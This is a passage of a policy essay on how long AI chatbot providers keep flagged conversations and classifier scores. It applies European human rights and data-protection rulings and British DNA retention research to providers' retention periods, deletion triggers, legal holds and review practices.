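Keeping data on most flagged users would be harder to justify than in the first row of the table, because a flag is weaker evidence than an arrest and may not concern a crime at all. If an arrest for a minor offence does not justify keeping data after the case is over, a mistaken flag for a minor breach is a poor reason to keep it for two years.

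Three years is also a somewhat arbitrary limit rather than a scientific finding. The Scottish Government's *Biometric data retention* describes a review carried out with Scotland's biometrics commissioner. The reviewers conceded that the retention periods were "arbitrary to an extent" but thought any period would be. They looked for the reasons behind the two- and three-year limits for people who accept a penalty instead of going to court, but found none recorded. They were reassured that the periods were short and that a judge had to approve any extension the law allowed. They also warned the police not to keep everything for the maximum period by default.

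### Britain's attempt to calculate a period

After losing *S. and Marper*, the British government tried to base a retention period on evidence. In 2009 the Home office, the interior ministry, proposed deleting the DNA profiles of most unconvicted adults after six years, and those of unconvicted adults arrested for terrorism or for serious violent or sexual offences after twelve.

Part of the evidence was a small study by Ken Pease, a criminologist at the Jill Dando Institute in London. Straight Statistics' *The DNA database* explains that he took 532 profiles collected by London police on 1 June in 2004, 2005 and 2006, all from people with no previous convictions, and checked how many of them had been arrested again. The group he followed for 42 months had a higher re-arrest rate than the one he followed for 54 months, although more time should normally mean more arrests. Chance could explain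 this because the groups contained different people, but if chance can have that effect, the sample is too small to support a choice between six and twelve years.

Critics also doubted that arrests were the right measure. Heresy Corner's *Decoding the DNA database* (2009) quotes the criminologists Keith Soothill and Brian Francis, who pointed out that an arrest comes at the start of the criminal process and that some people are much more likely to be arrested than others. If police keep stopping the same young men, their re-arrest rate will be high whether or not they commit more crimes.

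The Open Rights Group's *Keeping the right people on the DNA Database* also found that when police arrest someone again, they can take a new DNA sample and compare it with traces from old crimes. Deletion would therefore only delay many of the matches that the government expected to lose. The group complained that the government had confused matches with solved crimes and had assumed that everyone on the database was equally likely to offend.

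*The debate rumbles on* (Soothill and Francis, 2010) describes how the Home Office published a major revision of its analysis after the consultation drew 503 responses. The new method used hazard rates, which measure the chance that something happens to a person in a given year if it has not happened already. The statisticians estimated the rate of re-arrest for people who had been arrested but not convicted, and compared it with the rate for the general population. The idea was to keep the data until the two rates met, because after that the arrest no longer indicates a higher risk.

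The rates of re-arrest met after about six years, the period that Parliament chose for adults in 2010. That July, the Home Office (2010) repeated the analysis with convictions instead, and the rates for people with no previous convictions met after about three years. The Home Office's *DNA retention policy* later found that the risk for people charged with serious offences but not convicted reached the general level after just over three years at the earliest.

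This matched the Scottish period, which the new government had already promised to adopt. The result also depended heavily on the comparison group. The statisticians put the general population's risk at just under 4 per cent a year, according to Straight Statistics' *DNA retention analysis published at last*, but that population included people who already had cautions or convictions. Without them, the figure was about 2 per cent, and the two groups' rates never met in the available data. The Home Office warned that its results were sensitive to this choice.

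That criticism favours a longer period, whereas the criticism of arrest data favours a shorter one, so correcting the analysis might not have helped unconvicted people. *Considerations on the UK re-arrest hazard rate analysis* (Houlding and Wilson, 2011) concluded that the re-arrest data had "limited use in indicating risk of future offence". A paper with a nearly identical title, *Considerations on the UK re-arrest hazard data analysis* (2011), argues that the choice of statistical model can change the policy conclusion.

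How the risk of reconviction generally changes over time is less controversial. REF's *How quantitative criminology research has changed policy on offender management*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, reports that offenders' risk of reconviction fell quickly with time. By the age of 35, it had almost reached other people's risk of a first conviction. Records therefore become less informative as they age, but this doesn't establish exactly when to delete them.

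### The same calculation for a chatbot

Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider follows 1,000 users whose serious misuse of the service reviewers have confirmed. In the first year, 4 per cent seriously misuse it again, and the rate then halves each year, reaching 0.25 per cent in year five. That is also the yearly rate among similar users whom the provider has never flagged. For simplicity, each year's percentage is a share of the original 1,000, and no user is counted twice.

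| Year | Chance of renewed misuse | Users | Share of the five-year total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 40 | 52% |
| 2 | 2% | 20 | 77% |
| 3 | 1% | 10 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 100% |

The Home Office's method would give a period of about five years, because that is when the risk falls to the background rate. The method doesn't take into account how few cases the last two years add. A three-year limit would cover 70 of the 77.5 expected cases, or about 90 per cent. To cover the other seven or eight, the provider would have to keep the files of 930 people for up to two more years.

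Some of these users would have misused the service anyway, at the same rate as everyone else. If the provider subtracts that background rate from each year, three years covers 96 per cent of the remaining cases and two years covers 85 per cent.

The comparison group matters here too. If the true background rate were half as high, the two rates would meet in year six instead of year five. The difference is only a year because the risk in this example falls quickly. In the British data the risk fell slowly, so after a similar change the rates would meet only after the period the statisticians could observe.

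"Covers" also means only that the provider still has the old file when the person misuses the service again. If the new message is alarming enough by itself, the old file doesn't affect the decision. If the old file affects the decision in one case out of ten, the third year of storage, which involves 940 people at the start, would change one decision.

### What a provider would have to measure

To replace the invented figures with real ones, a provider would need the date and category of each first flag, the result of any review, and the date of the next confirmed misuse. It should not count the next flag instead, because a flag, like an arrest, does not prove wrongdoing, and a thriller writer like Marta would look like a repeat offender.

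The provider would also need a fair comparison group. People who use a chatbot more have more chances to be flagged, so the two groups should use the service about equally. The provider should choose the comparison group before it sees the results, and show how much the results change with a different one.

Two other problems are specific to providers. Banned users disappear from the data or return under new names, so a low rate of renewed misuse may only mean that the bans worked or that the provider failed to recognise returning users. A provider may also watch flagged users more closely and so find more misuse among them, even if they behave like everyone else. It could check this by giving reviewers a random sample of conversations from flagged and unflagged users without telling them which are which.

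Finally, the provider would have to record whether the older file changed what a reviewer decided.

A provider that deletes all flagged data after two years cannot learn what happens in year four. It could find out without keeping conversations by storing only a code, the dates, the misuse category and the review result for a limited sample of users. If the enforcement team had no access to these records, the provider could learn how quickly the risk falls without the team using them to ban anyone.

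### Four reasons for different periods

**The type of record** should matter most, because records differ so much in what they reveal and what they are for. In *P.N.*, the Court gave weight to photographs and fingerprints being less intrusive than DNA. By that reasoning, conversations should normally be kept for the shortest time. A banned account's identifiers can be kept longer, because the ban depends on them. A note that a reviewer dismissed a flag should be kept as long as any trace of that flag remains. The log of who opened a file should be kept longer than the file itself, so that a user can still find out about improper access.

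The **severity** of the suspected misuse supports longer storage because the provider has more harm to prevent. A plan to kill people can justify a storage period that would be far too long for spam. But relying on severity is dangerous when the only evidence for it is a classifier's label. The classifier gave the scene in Marta's novel one of its most severe labels, so a system that considered only severity would keep that innocent conversation among the longest.

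The retention period should therefore depend first on **the result of the review** and then on severity. Data about a confirmed plan for violence should be kept for a long time. If the case is unresolved, the period should be shorter, but long enough for the provider to resolve it. If a reviewer dismisses the flag, the severity of the original label matters little, because the reviewer has found that the label did not apply. Flagged data that nobody has reviewed should also have a short limit, so that a provider can't keep it longer by hiring fewer reviewers.

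Age matters in deciding how long to keep data because young people change quickly. German police in *Peruzzo and Martens* had to reconsider an adult's profile within ten years, a juvenile's within five and a child's within two. Saxony's rules in *P.N.* normally allowed data to be kept for five years for adults and two for children. The abandoned British plan would also have halved the period for unconvicted minors, but the 2012 Act did not keep that distinction.

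A provider could likewise halve its normal periods for users under 18. It should still be able to extend the period for a particular teenager whose messages are serious, because young people can also be dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, was only 18. The provider should rely on what it already knows about users' ages, because asking every flagged user for a passport would create a new set of sensitive records.

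Such a system is more complicated to run than a single time limit. The Northern Irish judge in Gaughran's case worried about this burden, but a police force in 2012 had more reason to worry about it than an AI company does. Microsoft's monitoring system already assigns a category and a severity level to harmful passages, and any provider that reviews flags must record the result. Software can use this information to set a deletion date.

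Complexity is a problem if it makes the rules impossible to understand. A provider could avoid this by publishing a short table with a few levels of severity and three possible review results. It should not create a separate retention period for every kind of misuse.

### Anthropic's two years for conversations

Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged content compares well with the police cases. It is shorter than the period applied to any of the convicted people in them, and a year shorter than Scotland's three-year limit. In the invented example, it would cover 77 per cent of renewed misuse. The British government's best examples in *S. and Marper* also fell within about two years.

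The Strasbourg test also gives Anthropic some room. In *Gaughran*, the Court stressed that a measure is not disproportionate merely because a less restrictive one was possible. If a state had weighed the evidence and chosen a two-year retention period, the judges might accept that choice even if they would have preferred one year. Anthropic would have less room under the GDPR's stricter test of necessity.

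Anthropic's two years compares less well with Scotland's three once the type of data and the people affected are considered. A conversation can reveal far more than a fingerprint. Scotland's period applies only after prosecutors have brought a serious case to court, while Anthropic's can begin with an automated flag for any violation of its usage policy. The published rule is the same for a plan for mass murder and a minor breach, for a child and an adult, and for a confirmed flag and a dismissed one.

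Anthropic says it keeps flagged chats for "up to" two years, but not how long it usually keeps them. If it deletes most within weeks and keeps only the worst for two years, it already varies the period without saying so. If it keeps nearly all of them for two years, the limit is a norm rather than a maximum, as it was in *Aycaguer*. Anthropic could show which is true by publishing how old flagged chats are when it deletes them.

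Two years is therefore a defensible maximum for serious violations that a person has confirmed. It is too long for Marta's dismissed flag and for a minor breach that the user has not repeated. The company might be able to justify two years for an unresolved threat, but it would need evidence about what it finds in the second year.

### Anthropic's seven years for scores

The seven-year limit on classifier scores is harder to defend, but there is a serious case for it. A score contains none of the user's words, so storing it intrudes much less than storing the chat. Scores from several years could reveal a pattern that develops slowly, or show whether a new classifier makes fewer mistakes than an old one. A provider would also need them to measure how quickly the risk of renewed misuse falls.

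A long retention period might also help a company defend itself in lawsuits. In England, for example, a customer normally has six years to sue over a broken contract, and the company may want a record of why it closed an account. But a score without its conversation would be weak evidence.

Anthropic can get most of the other benefits without knowing whose scores it has. It can compare classifiers using scores without names, and it can study renewed misuse by using a code to link scores from the same person. The GDPR permits longer storage for research and statistics if the company protects people's rights, for example by separating the data from their identities.

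Anthropic needs scores linked to an account it can act against only when searching for patterns that develop slowly. In the invented example, a confirmed offender is no riskier than anyone else by year five, so keeping the scores linked for another two years would add nothing. Real risk may fall more slowly, but many people with scores never misused the service.

Seven years looks especially long compared with the limits on police in England and Wales. There, if someone is charged with a serious offence but not convicted, the police must normally delete their DNA profile after three years, or five if a court agrees. Anthropic's published terms would let it keep Marta's score, which links her to mass violence, for seven years, even though she has never been charged.

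Anthropic could keep most of the benefit by cutting the link between the score and the account when it deletes the conversation. For a confirmed, serious violation, it could keep the link longer, along with the reviewer's decision and reasons. It could keep the remaining scores in a research dataset for seven years and use them to improve the classifier, but they could not count against Marta when she starts her next book.

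## Which events should trigger deletion

A retention period ends on a date the provider chose in advance, regardless of what happens before then. A deletion trigger is an event that removes the reason for keeping the record, and this can happen on the second day of a two-year period. Once a reviewer has read thriller writer Marta's manuscript and dismissed her flag, the provider knows the suspicion was mistaken and no longer has a reason to keep the record.

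Providers need both time limits and events that trigger deletion. A vague threat that nobody follows up may never be resolved, so only a time limit will ensure that the record is deleted. But a provider that has only time limits keeps cleared users' chats as if their flags were still open. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on three files that police kept after the suspicion behind them had come to nothing.

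### Stolen books, a quarrel and some visiting cards

In February 2004, French police investigated a Paris man for stealing books and took his fingerprints. An appeal court acquitted him a year later. In September 2005 the police detained him over another book theft and took a second set of prints, but prosecutors dropped that case after four months. He asked them to delete both sets. The prosecutor deleted the first and kept the second, supposedly for the man's benefit, because the prints could clear him if a criminal used his name. A judge upheld the refusal, reasoning that investigators needed as complete a database as possible.

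French rules let the police keep fingerprints for up to 25 years. In *Case of M.K. v. France* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 8 after a man's prints were kept. The judges thought the argument that keeping prints protects against identity theft would justify storing information on the whole French population. The rules also covered minor offences and did not distinguish between convicted and unconvicted people. The man could request deletion at any time, but the judges called this safeguard "theoretical and illusory" because his request conflicted with the investigators' interest in a full database. Early deletion was so unlikely that the 25-year period was practically indefinite. France later erased his prints, according to the Council of Europe.

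The second case began with a violent quarrel between François Xavier Brunet and his partner in October 2008. She complained to the prosecutor, and the police detained him. The next day the couple wrote to the prosecutor together to dispute the wording of the accusation. The prosecutor dropped the case after they completed mediation, but Brunet's entry in a national police database was due to remain for 20 years. The prosecutor refused to delete it. French law allowed deletion if a case had failed for lack of evidence, but not after mediation.

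In *Affaire Brunet c. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not a real review, because the prosecutor had no power to consider whether the entry still served a purpose. France had by then changed the law so that entries like Brunet's would carry a note of the dropped case and would no longer appear in certain background checks. But the note did not shorten the 20-year retention period, and the court still found a violation and awarded Brunet 3,000 euros. A provider that marks Marta's flag "dismissed" but keeps her chat for the full two years likewise corrects the record without shortening how long it is kept.

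Sabrina Khelili's file came from even weaker evidence. In 1993, police in Geneva found visiting cards on her in which a "nice, pretty woman" offered to meet a man for an occasional drink. They recorded her as a prostitute, which she always denied. In 2005 the police chief had her profession changed to dressmaker in the computer system, but the old label stayed on the case files about her. Switzerland's highest court allowed this, agreeing that nobody had proved the claim, but it thought police reports could still mention that officers had suspected it. Geneva law set no fixed limit on how long the reports could mention the suspicion.

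In *Affaire Khelili c. Suisse* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police may sometimes keep data because a person might reoffend. But the police had labelled Khelili a prostitute in their records on a vague suspicion that no concrete facts supported. Her minor conviction for insults and misuse of a telephone had too little to do with the label, and no one had argued that removing the word would be technically difficult. The court found a violation and awarded her 15,000 euros.

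None of these judgments requires the police to delete a file on the day a case collapses. France lost twice because it kept records for very long periods with little chance of deletion, so a provider that deleted every flag after a month might not need triggers, but one that keeps chats for up to two years and scores for up to seven does. Whoever decides on deletion must be able to consider whether the record is still useful, and a correction must reach every copy. Deletion also should not depend on a request, because Marta can't ask a provider to delete a flag she doesn't know about.

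### What should go after each event

| Event | What should go | What may stay |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer rejects the flag | The flagged copy of the chat, the score, any summary based on them | A short note of the dismissal, the access log |
| An appeal succeeds because the user broke no rule | The same records, the ban and the identifiers that enforce it | The appeal decision |
| The provider withdraws a rule or classifier as faulty | Every unreviewed flag it produced | Confirmed violations after a second look, scores without names |
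| Police close a referred case without action | The accusation of a crime, and everything else if the content was harmless | The record of a confirmed breach of the provider's own rules |
| The user asks for erasure | Whatever the provider can't show it still needs | Evidence for an open flag, a valid ban or a legal claim |

**After a reviewer rejects a flag**, the provider should delete only the copy it holds because of the flag. If the chat is still in the user's history, it should stay there, since the user may want to keep working on it. If the user has already deleted the chat, the provider can put the flagged copy on its ordinary deletion schedule. At Anthropic, the usual 30 days would also give a second reviewer time to catch a mistake. The note of the dismissal must not count against the user.

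**After a successful appeal**, what the provider should delete depends largely on why the appeal succeeded. If the user broke no rule, the provider has to remove her identifiers from its list of banned people, or the system that looks for returning offenders may close her next account. If she did break a rule but the ban was too harsh, the provider can keep a record of the breach for as long as it keeps records of other minor violations. Whoever decides the appeal should be free to order deletion in either situation. For Brunet, the official reason for dropping his case determined whether his data could be deleted, before anyone could consider him or his file.

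**A faulty classifier** can make thousands of flags unreliable. It might treat every question about fertiliser as bomb-making, much as the Geneva police in effect treated a flirtatious card as proof of prostitution. Software can find all the unreviewed flags that came from the faulty version, so the provider can delete them without anyone reading each chat. Flags that a person confirmed have better support, but the reviewer may have trusted the label too much, so someone should check them again. The provider can keep the scores without names to study what went wrong.

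An ordinary classifier update should not trigger deletion of all flagged chats, because a provider that deleted them with every update would soon have none left. The provider could instead run the new version on the stored chats and delete the unreviewed ones it no longer flags. If the provider relaxes a rule because the conduct was harmless, it should also delete the old flags for that conduct.

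**When the police take no action**, two organisations have to delete data, and either may fail to do so. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States forwards reports of suspected abuse images to police forces abroad. In 2020, Irish police established that 471 of the reports they received, more than 11 per cent, did not concern abuse material. Some contained pictures of children playing on a beach. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' statement *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022), the police cleared the people involved but kept their data, including email addresses and screen names. The police defended the practice, RTÉ reported, and Ireland's data-protection regulator asked them for information about it.

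If the police find that a reported picture is harmless, the provider should treat the flag as dismissed. But police often close a case because the evidence is too thin or the words were not a crime, and the provider may still have a confirmed breach of its own rules. It can then keep the record that the user sent violent threats, but should delete the label "planning murder". Similarly, a German stadium ban outlasted the criminal investigation because the club had its own factual reasons for it.

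The provider may never learn that the police have closed a case. It could ask them at fixed intervals whether the case is still open, and delete the referral file unless they confirm that it is. If the provider clears a user it has already referred, it should tell the police, who might otherwise keep investigating that user.

### Would deletion hide a slow pattern?

Deleting flags once reviewers dismiss them could help a patient attacker. He might ask in January how to scan a company's network, in March how to switch off its backups, in May how to encrypt files quickly and in July how to word a payment demand. Each request has an innocent explanation, so reviewers dismiss each flag. Together, the four requests describe a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them.

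The July reviewer would still see three notes of dismissed flags for cyberattacks, which is a good reason to read the new chat closely. A security researcher who tests networks would have the same three notes, so the notes alone do not prove misuse. For technical requests, a note could also name what the user asked for, such as "switching off backups". That would reveal little about the user's life but would let a reviewer see that the requests fit together. The older chats may still be in the account, unless the user has deleted them.

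The provider therefore loses the full text only if the user spaces out his requests, satisfies a reviewer each time and deletes his chats as he goes. That loss matters because wording and context can show intent in a way that a note cannot. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing doesn't settle whether notes alone would be enough, because its automated systems still compare whole conversations before they send the company a signal.

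Reviewers can reduce the loss by not dismissing flags they still have doubts about. A reviewer who finds the question about backups odd can leave the flag open, record the specific fact that concerns them and let the shorter limit for unresolved cases apply. The police never had such a fact in Khelili's case. Cautious reviewers may leave almost every flag open, which would make the trigger as illusory as the French right to deletion. Providers can check for this by tracking how many flags each reviewer leaves open and how many of those later turn out to matter.

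The argument about slow patterns would also support keeping everybody's chats, because an attacker could ask four questions that no classifier flags. The judges in *M.K.* rejected the argument about identity theft because it would likewise have justified keeping everybody's data.

### When the user asks for erasure

A request under Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, has more force than clicking "delete" in a chatbot. The right applies on certain grounds, and three of them matter most for flagged data:

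- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them.
- It has processed the data unlawfully.
- The person has objected to the processing, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.

The company normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, it has to explain why and tell the person how to complain.

Article 17 also has exceptions. A company may keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep, or that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. It may also keep data for research or statistics if erasure would seriously damage that work and suitable safeguards are in place. There is no general exception for preventing misuse, although national laws can limit the right to erasure for public safety reasons. A provider that refuses on safety grounds therefore usually has to show that it still needs the particular record.

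A provider will find it harder to refuse deletion if the user has objected to the processing of their data. An older version of Anthropic's privacy policy bases misuse detection on the company's legitimate interests, and people can object to processing on that basis. In that version, Anthropic promises to stop processing the data after an objection unless it can demonstrate "compelling legitimate grounds" or needs the data for legal claims. If a provider's own reviewer has cleared the user, a general statement that old chats may be useful would be a weak answer to an objection.

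How the provider handles Marta's deletion request should depend on the status of the flag. If she asks after the flag has been dismissed, the provider has no good reason to keep her manuscript. If the flag is still open, the provider can refuse for now, because otherwise someone planning an attack could erase the evidence by requesting deletion. But it has to answer her within a month, so her request should move the flag to the front of the queue for human review. If she has broken a rule and the provider has banned her, it can keep the passages that prove the violation and delete the ones about her antidepressant.

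Refusing a deletion request can reveal to the user that their data was flagged, which could harm an investigation if the provider has just referred them to the police. The provider may be justified in delaying its explanation while that risk lasts, but it shouldn't claim to hold no flagged data.

### Scores, bans and trained classifiers

A provider that deletes a chat must also decide what to do with the records made from it. A score linked to Marta's account is personal data about her, and after the flag is dismissed it is also a false accusation. Keeping the score after deleting the chat would repeat the mistake of the Geneva police, who corrected one database but left the label in other files. A model's summary of her account can also preserve the accusation, for example by describing her as someone who "repeatedly asks about workplace attacks". The provider should delete such a summary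 or have the model write a new one without the dismissed chat.

To make deletion reliable, a provider could give every flag a number and attach that number to each record that comes from the flag. When a reviewer dismisses the flag, the system would look up the number, schedule the flagged chat and the score for deletion, rebuild the summary and remove any entry on a ban list. It would then record the dismissal and tell anyone who had received the data, which the GDPR generally requires after an erasure. Without these links, an employee would have to search each database separately and could easily miss a copy.

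If a ban is valid, the provider still needs enough data to recognise the person, along with the rule they broke and the date. It can store a hash of their email address and compare it with hashes of the addresses used in new registrations, so it doesn't have to keep the address in readable form.

Providers may need to correct training copies as well as delete them. If someone labelled Marta's scene "attack planning" in the training data before a reviewer cleared her, the next classifier may learn to flag novelists. The provider should therefore correct the label as soon as the reviewer dismisses the flag. It can then delete the copy or keep only an anonymous version.

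Deleting the copy does not change a classifier that has already been trained on it. Whether the GDPR requires the provider to retrain the classifier depends largely on whether the finished model still contains personal data. A classifier is unlikely to reveal Marta's words, so retraining it for her alone would be expensive and do little to protect her. It would be enough to leave her chat out of the training data for the next version.

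The risk is greater with models that write text. Anthropic's older policy allowed it to train "internal generative models" on flagged content. A provider that does this should test whether the model can reproduce the flagged chats, and restrict or retrain it if it can. The safest approach is to train generative models only on rewritten versions of flagged chats, since deleting the chats later can't reliably remove them from the model.

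### When the law stops deletion

A legal hold can suspend all of these triggers. The largest one imposed on a chatbot company so far came from a copyright case in which The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles. On 13 May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered the company to preserve its ChatGPT data, according to Mashable's *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025). The order covered all output logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves.

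According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most API customers, but not to the Enterprise and Edu versions or to API customers with zero data retention. In June 2025 the company could not tell users when the storage would end. It said it kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations.

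OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to almost 90 websites that the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from. The order sets no date for deleting any of these logs, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists court filings from as late as October 2026.

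OpenAI could therefore have stored a chat about a divorce for over a year after the user deleted it in July 2025, because of a dispute about newspaper articles. The publishers had a legitimate concern that OpenAI might otherwise destroy evidence of copied articles. But very few of the preserved chats can have had much to do with journalism.

American law can also put a hold on deletion without a lawsuit. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 18, §2258A*, when a provider reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the national clearing house, the report counts as a request to preserve its contents for a year. The period was 90 days until the U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended it. A provider may choose to keep the material longer, but only to prevent online child sexual exploitation or reduce its spread. The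 act also requires providers to store the material in line with a federal cybersecurity standard.

The extension helps investigators, who may need months to get to a report. But the act has no provision for deleting material early when a report turns out to be mistaken. If an American company had reported one of the Irish beach pictures, it would apparently have had to keep the picture for a year, even if the police had cleared the family within a week. It would be hard to argue that keeping the picture after that helped to prevent abuse.

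### Keeping a hold narrow

During a hold, a provider can't delete a record, but it can take the record out of everyday use. If a reviewer dismisses a flag while the hold is in force, the provider can move the chat to a locked store that neither the safety team nor the people who train classifiers can open. The safety team would then see only the note of the dismissal, as if the provider had deleted the chat. OpenAI's separate system for the preserved logs shows that a company can do this on a very large scale.

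The provider can also ask the court to limit the hold to data relevant to the case. If Marta's boss sued her for libel, a hold could cover only the chats in which she mentions him. A random sample of chats might be nearly as useful as all of them for answering a question about a whole service, such as how often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles. The publishers' list of websites is a rough example of a narrower hold, although it came only after the broad hold had run for months.

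European users have some further protection because Article 17's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so an American court order doesn't automatically qualify. The provider might still rely on the exception for legal claims, but it would have to show that it needs this user's data for the claim, which would be difficult for a chat about a divorce.

Holds also need an end date or a review date. The ordinary retention period should keep running during a hold, so that overdue data is deleted as soon as the hold ends. If the period restarted when the hold ended, a chat due for deletion after 30 days could be kept for the whole lawsuit and another 30 days.

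The 2025 order also gives providers a reason to delete data promptly. It could not apply to the prompts of customers with zero data retention because there was nothing to preserve. Similarly, if a provider deletes a chat soon after clearing the user, a later order cannot preserve it, but if the chat is still being held for a two-year period, the provider may have to keep it until the dispute ends. Prompt deletion is acceptable only if the provider follows a fixed schedule and stops deleting as soon as it expects a dispute, because otherwise it would be a way of destroying evidence.

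## Who should review retained data, and when

Most deletion triggers depend on a person. A provider deletes the flagged chat of Marta, the thriller writer, when a reviewer dismisses the flag. If no one reviews the flag, the chat stays until the retention period ends. Someone also has to notice when a threat that looked serious in March no longer matters in December, and someone outside the company has to be able to check whether the company does these reviews and deletions.

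Checking flags, periodically reviewing records and supervising the system from outside are separate jobs, and a provider can do one well while neglecting the others. Whoever checks a flag decides whether the classifier was right about what the user wrote. In a periodic review, the provider decides whether it still needs the record, and the answer can change even if the flag was correct. If a man threatened his former boss two years ago and has since asked only about gardening, the flag is still accurate, but the record may be of little use. An outside supervisor looks at the whole system and might find that reviewers confirm nine in ten flags in under a minute each, which nobody could tell from a single file.

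### John Catt and the extremism database

*Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), a European Court of Human Rights case, shows what can happen when periodic review is mostly a formality. John Catt, born in 1925, had been going to peace demonstrations since 1948. In 2005 he joined protests by Smash EDO, which wanted to close a weapons company's factory in Brighton. Some of the protests involved serious disorder, so the police watched them closely. Officers arrested Catt twice for obstructing the road, but he was never convicted.

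In March 2010 he asked the police what information they held about him. They sent 66 entries from a database known as the "Extremism database". Most were reports on other people or events that mentioned him in passing. A typical entry gave his name, address and date of birth and recorded that he had been present. Thirteen concerned other events, including a trade union conference and a demonstration outside the Labour Party conference. He asked the police to delete the entries, and they refused without giving a reason.

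In Britain, the Court of Appeal sided with Catt, partly because the officer in charge of the database never claimed that years of information about him had helped the police. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by four to one. Lord Sumption considered the intrusion minor because Catt had protested in public, and he was reassured that the police periodically reviewed their records. Lord Toulson dissented. The police had concluded in 2010 that Catt was not known to have acted violently, and Toulson could not see what they gained from a permanent list of Catt's protests.

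The guidance behind those reviews told the police to keep a record for at least six years and then consider whether they still needed it. It set no fixed date for later reviews or for deletion. The police deleted most of the entries about Catt in 2012, but only because revelations about undercover officers had led to an official inspection. After the Supreme Court ruled, they found four more records that mentioned him and could not explain why they had not disclosed them.

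The Strasbourg judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8. They accepted that the police had good reason to collect the information and perhaps to keep it for a while. But because the rules set no maximum retention period, Catt's protection depended entirely on the reviews, and it was unclear whether anyone had carried them out "in any meaningful way". The entries also revealed his political opinions, which the law protects more strongly than ordinary personal data. The judges thought keeping the entries must have discouraged protest.

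The government argued that finding and deleting every entry would be too much work. The judges cited the 2012 deletions as proof that the police could do it. They added that a state cannot build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty as a reason to keep its contents. A provider whose flagged chats are scattered across several systems would have trouble making the same argument.

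Flagged chats can reveal political opinions too. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a banned group's manifesto might trigger an extremism classifier, and the record would link her name to that group. A reviewer who opens her file a year later should need a better reason to keep it than to keep a file about attempted fraud.

### Two rulings from Luxembourg

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled on periodic review in two cases about police databases. The first, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-118/22* (2024), concerned a Bulgarian man convicted of failing to tell the truth as a witness. He served a one-year suspended sentence and was then legally rehabilitated, which removed the conviction from his criminal record. The police still planned to keep his fingerprints, photograph and DNA until he died, and Bulgarian law gave him no way to have them deleted.

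The Court of Justice held that EU law forbids applying such a rule to everyone convicted of an intentional offence, because they do not all present the same risk. The police must periodically review whether they still need the data, and if they do not, the person must have a right to have it deleted. The judges treated rehabilitation as a possible sign of lower risk, because under Bulgarian law it required a period without further offences. They also said that people should normally learn how long their data will be stored or, if that is impossible, the criteria for setting the period, so that they can check whether it is appropriate.

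In *JH v Policejní prezidium* (2025), a Czech official objected after police took his fingerprints and DNA during an investigation. A court later convicted him of misconduct in office. Czech law set no maximum period for keeping the data but required the police to check at least every three years whether they still needed them. The EU Court of Justice accepted the lack of a maximum, provided that the interval between reviews is appropriate and the police check each time whether keeping the data is still strictly necessary. It left the Czech court to decide whether three years was short enough.

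The ruling also requires the police to reconsider a file within a reasonable time, without waiting for the next scheduled review, if the person's criminal status changes in a way that matters to the purpose of the storage. If the police rely on unpublished internal rules, they cannot defend themselves in court by pointing to those rules and have to prove separately that they needed the data. A provider that answered Marta's complaint by citing a confidential retention manual would be in a similar position.

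Both rulings interpret a directive that binds police forces, not companies, but under the GDPR's preamble companies should also set time limits for deletion or for periodic review. A provider that deletes everything on a fixed date after a short period could fairly argue that it meets this standard without reviewing anything. That argument doesn't work for an open-ended exception, such as Anthropic's for combating violations, because without an end date only a real review can show that the data is still needed.

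A review every three years would also be pointless for a record kept for at most two years. A review every six months would give the provider three chances to delete it early.

### Stricter safeguards as more people see the data

Britain's intelligence services used to intercept huge numbers of messages crossing the country's borders and search them for threats. After Edward Snowden revealed such programmes, journalists and human-rights groups complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the judges accepted that a state may run such a system but required "end-to-end safeguards". The state must assess at every stage whether the intrusion is necessary, an independent body must authorise the operation before it starts, and independent supervision must continue throughout.

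The judges treated interception as a process that becomes more intrusive as it goes on. Briefly collecting messages and discarding most of them is not a particularly serious interference. The need for protection is greatest when an analyst examines what a particular person wrote. Misuse monitoring has similar stages.

| British interception | Misuse monitoring | A suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
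| Collect messages in bulk | Scan and briefly log all chats | A published purpose and a short time limit |
| Search them automatically | Flag some with a classifier | Regular tests of the classifier for each category |
| Have an analyst read the results | Have a reviewer read the chat | A recorded reason and a log of access |
| Keep, use or share them | Keep a file, ban or refer the user | Approval by a second person and a date for the next review |

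The judges were especially concerned about searches linked to an identifiable person, for example by email address. The services must record a justification for each one and have someone else check it before the search. The equivalent at a provider would be an employee typing Marta's email address into a search tool to see everything she has written. One flagged chat should not automatically allow a reviewer to do that.

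According to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), Britain lost because a minister rather than an independent body authorised the interception, applications did not list the categories of search terms, and nobody had to approve searches for individuals in advance. The judges praised the commissioner who inspected the system and the tribunal that heard complaints, but these could not make up for the lack of controls at the start. Similarly, a good appeals team would not excuse a provider that lets any employee open any flagged chat.

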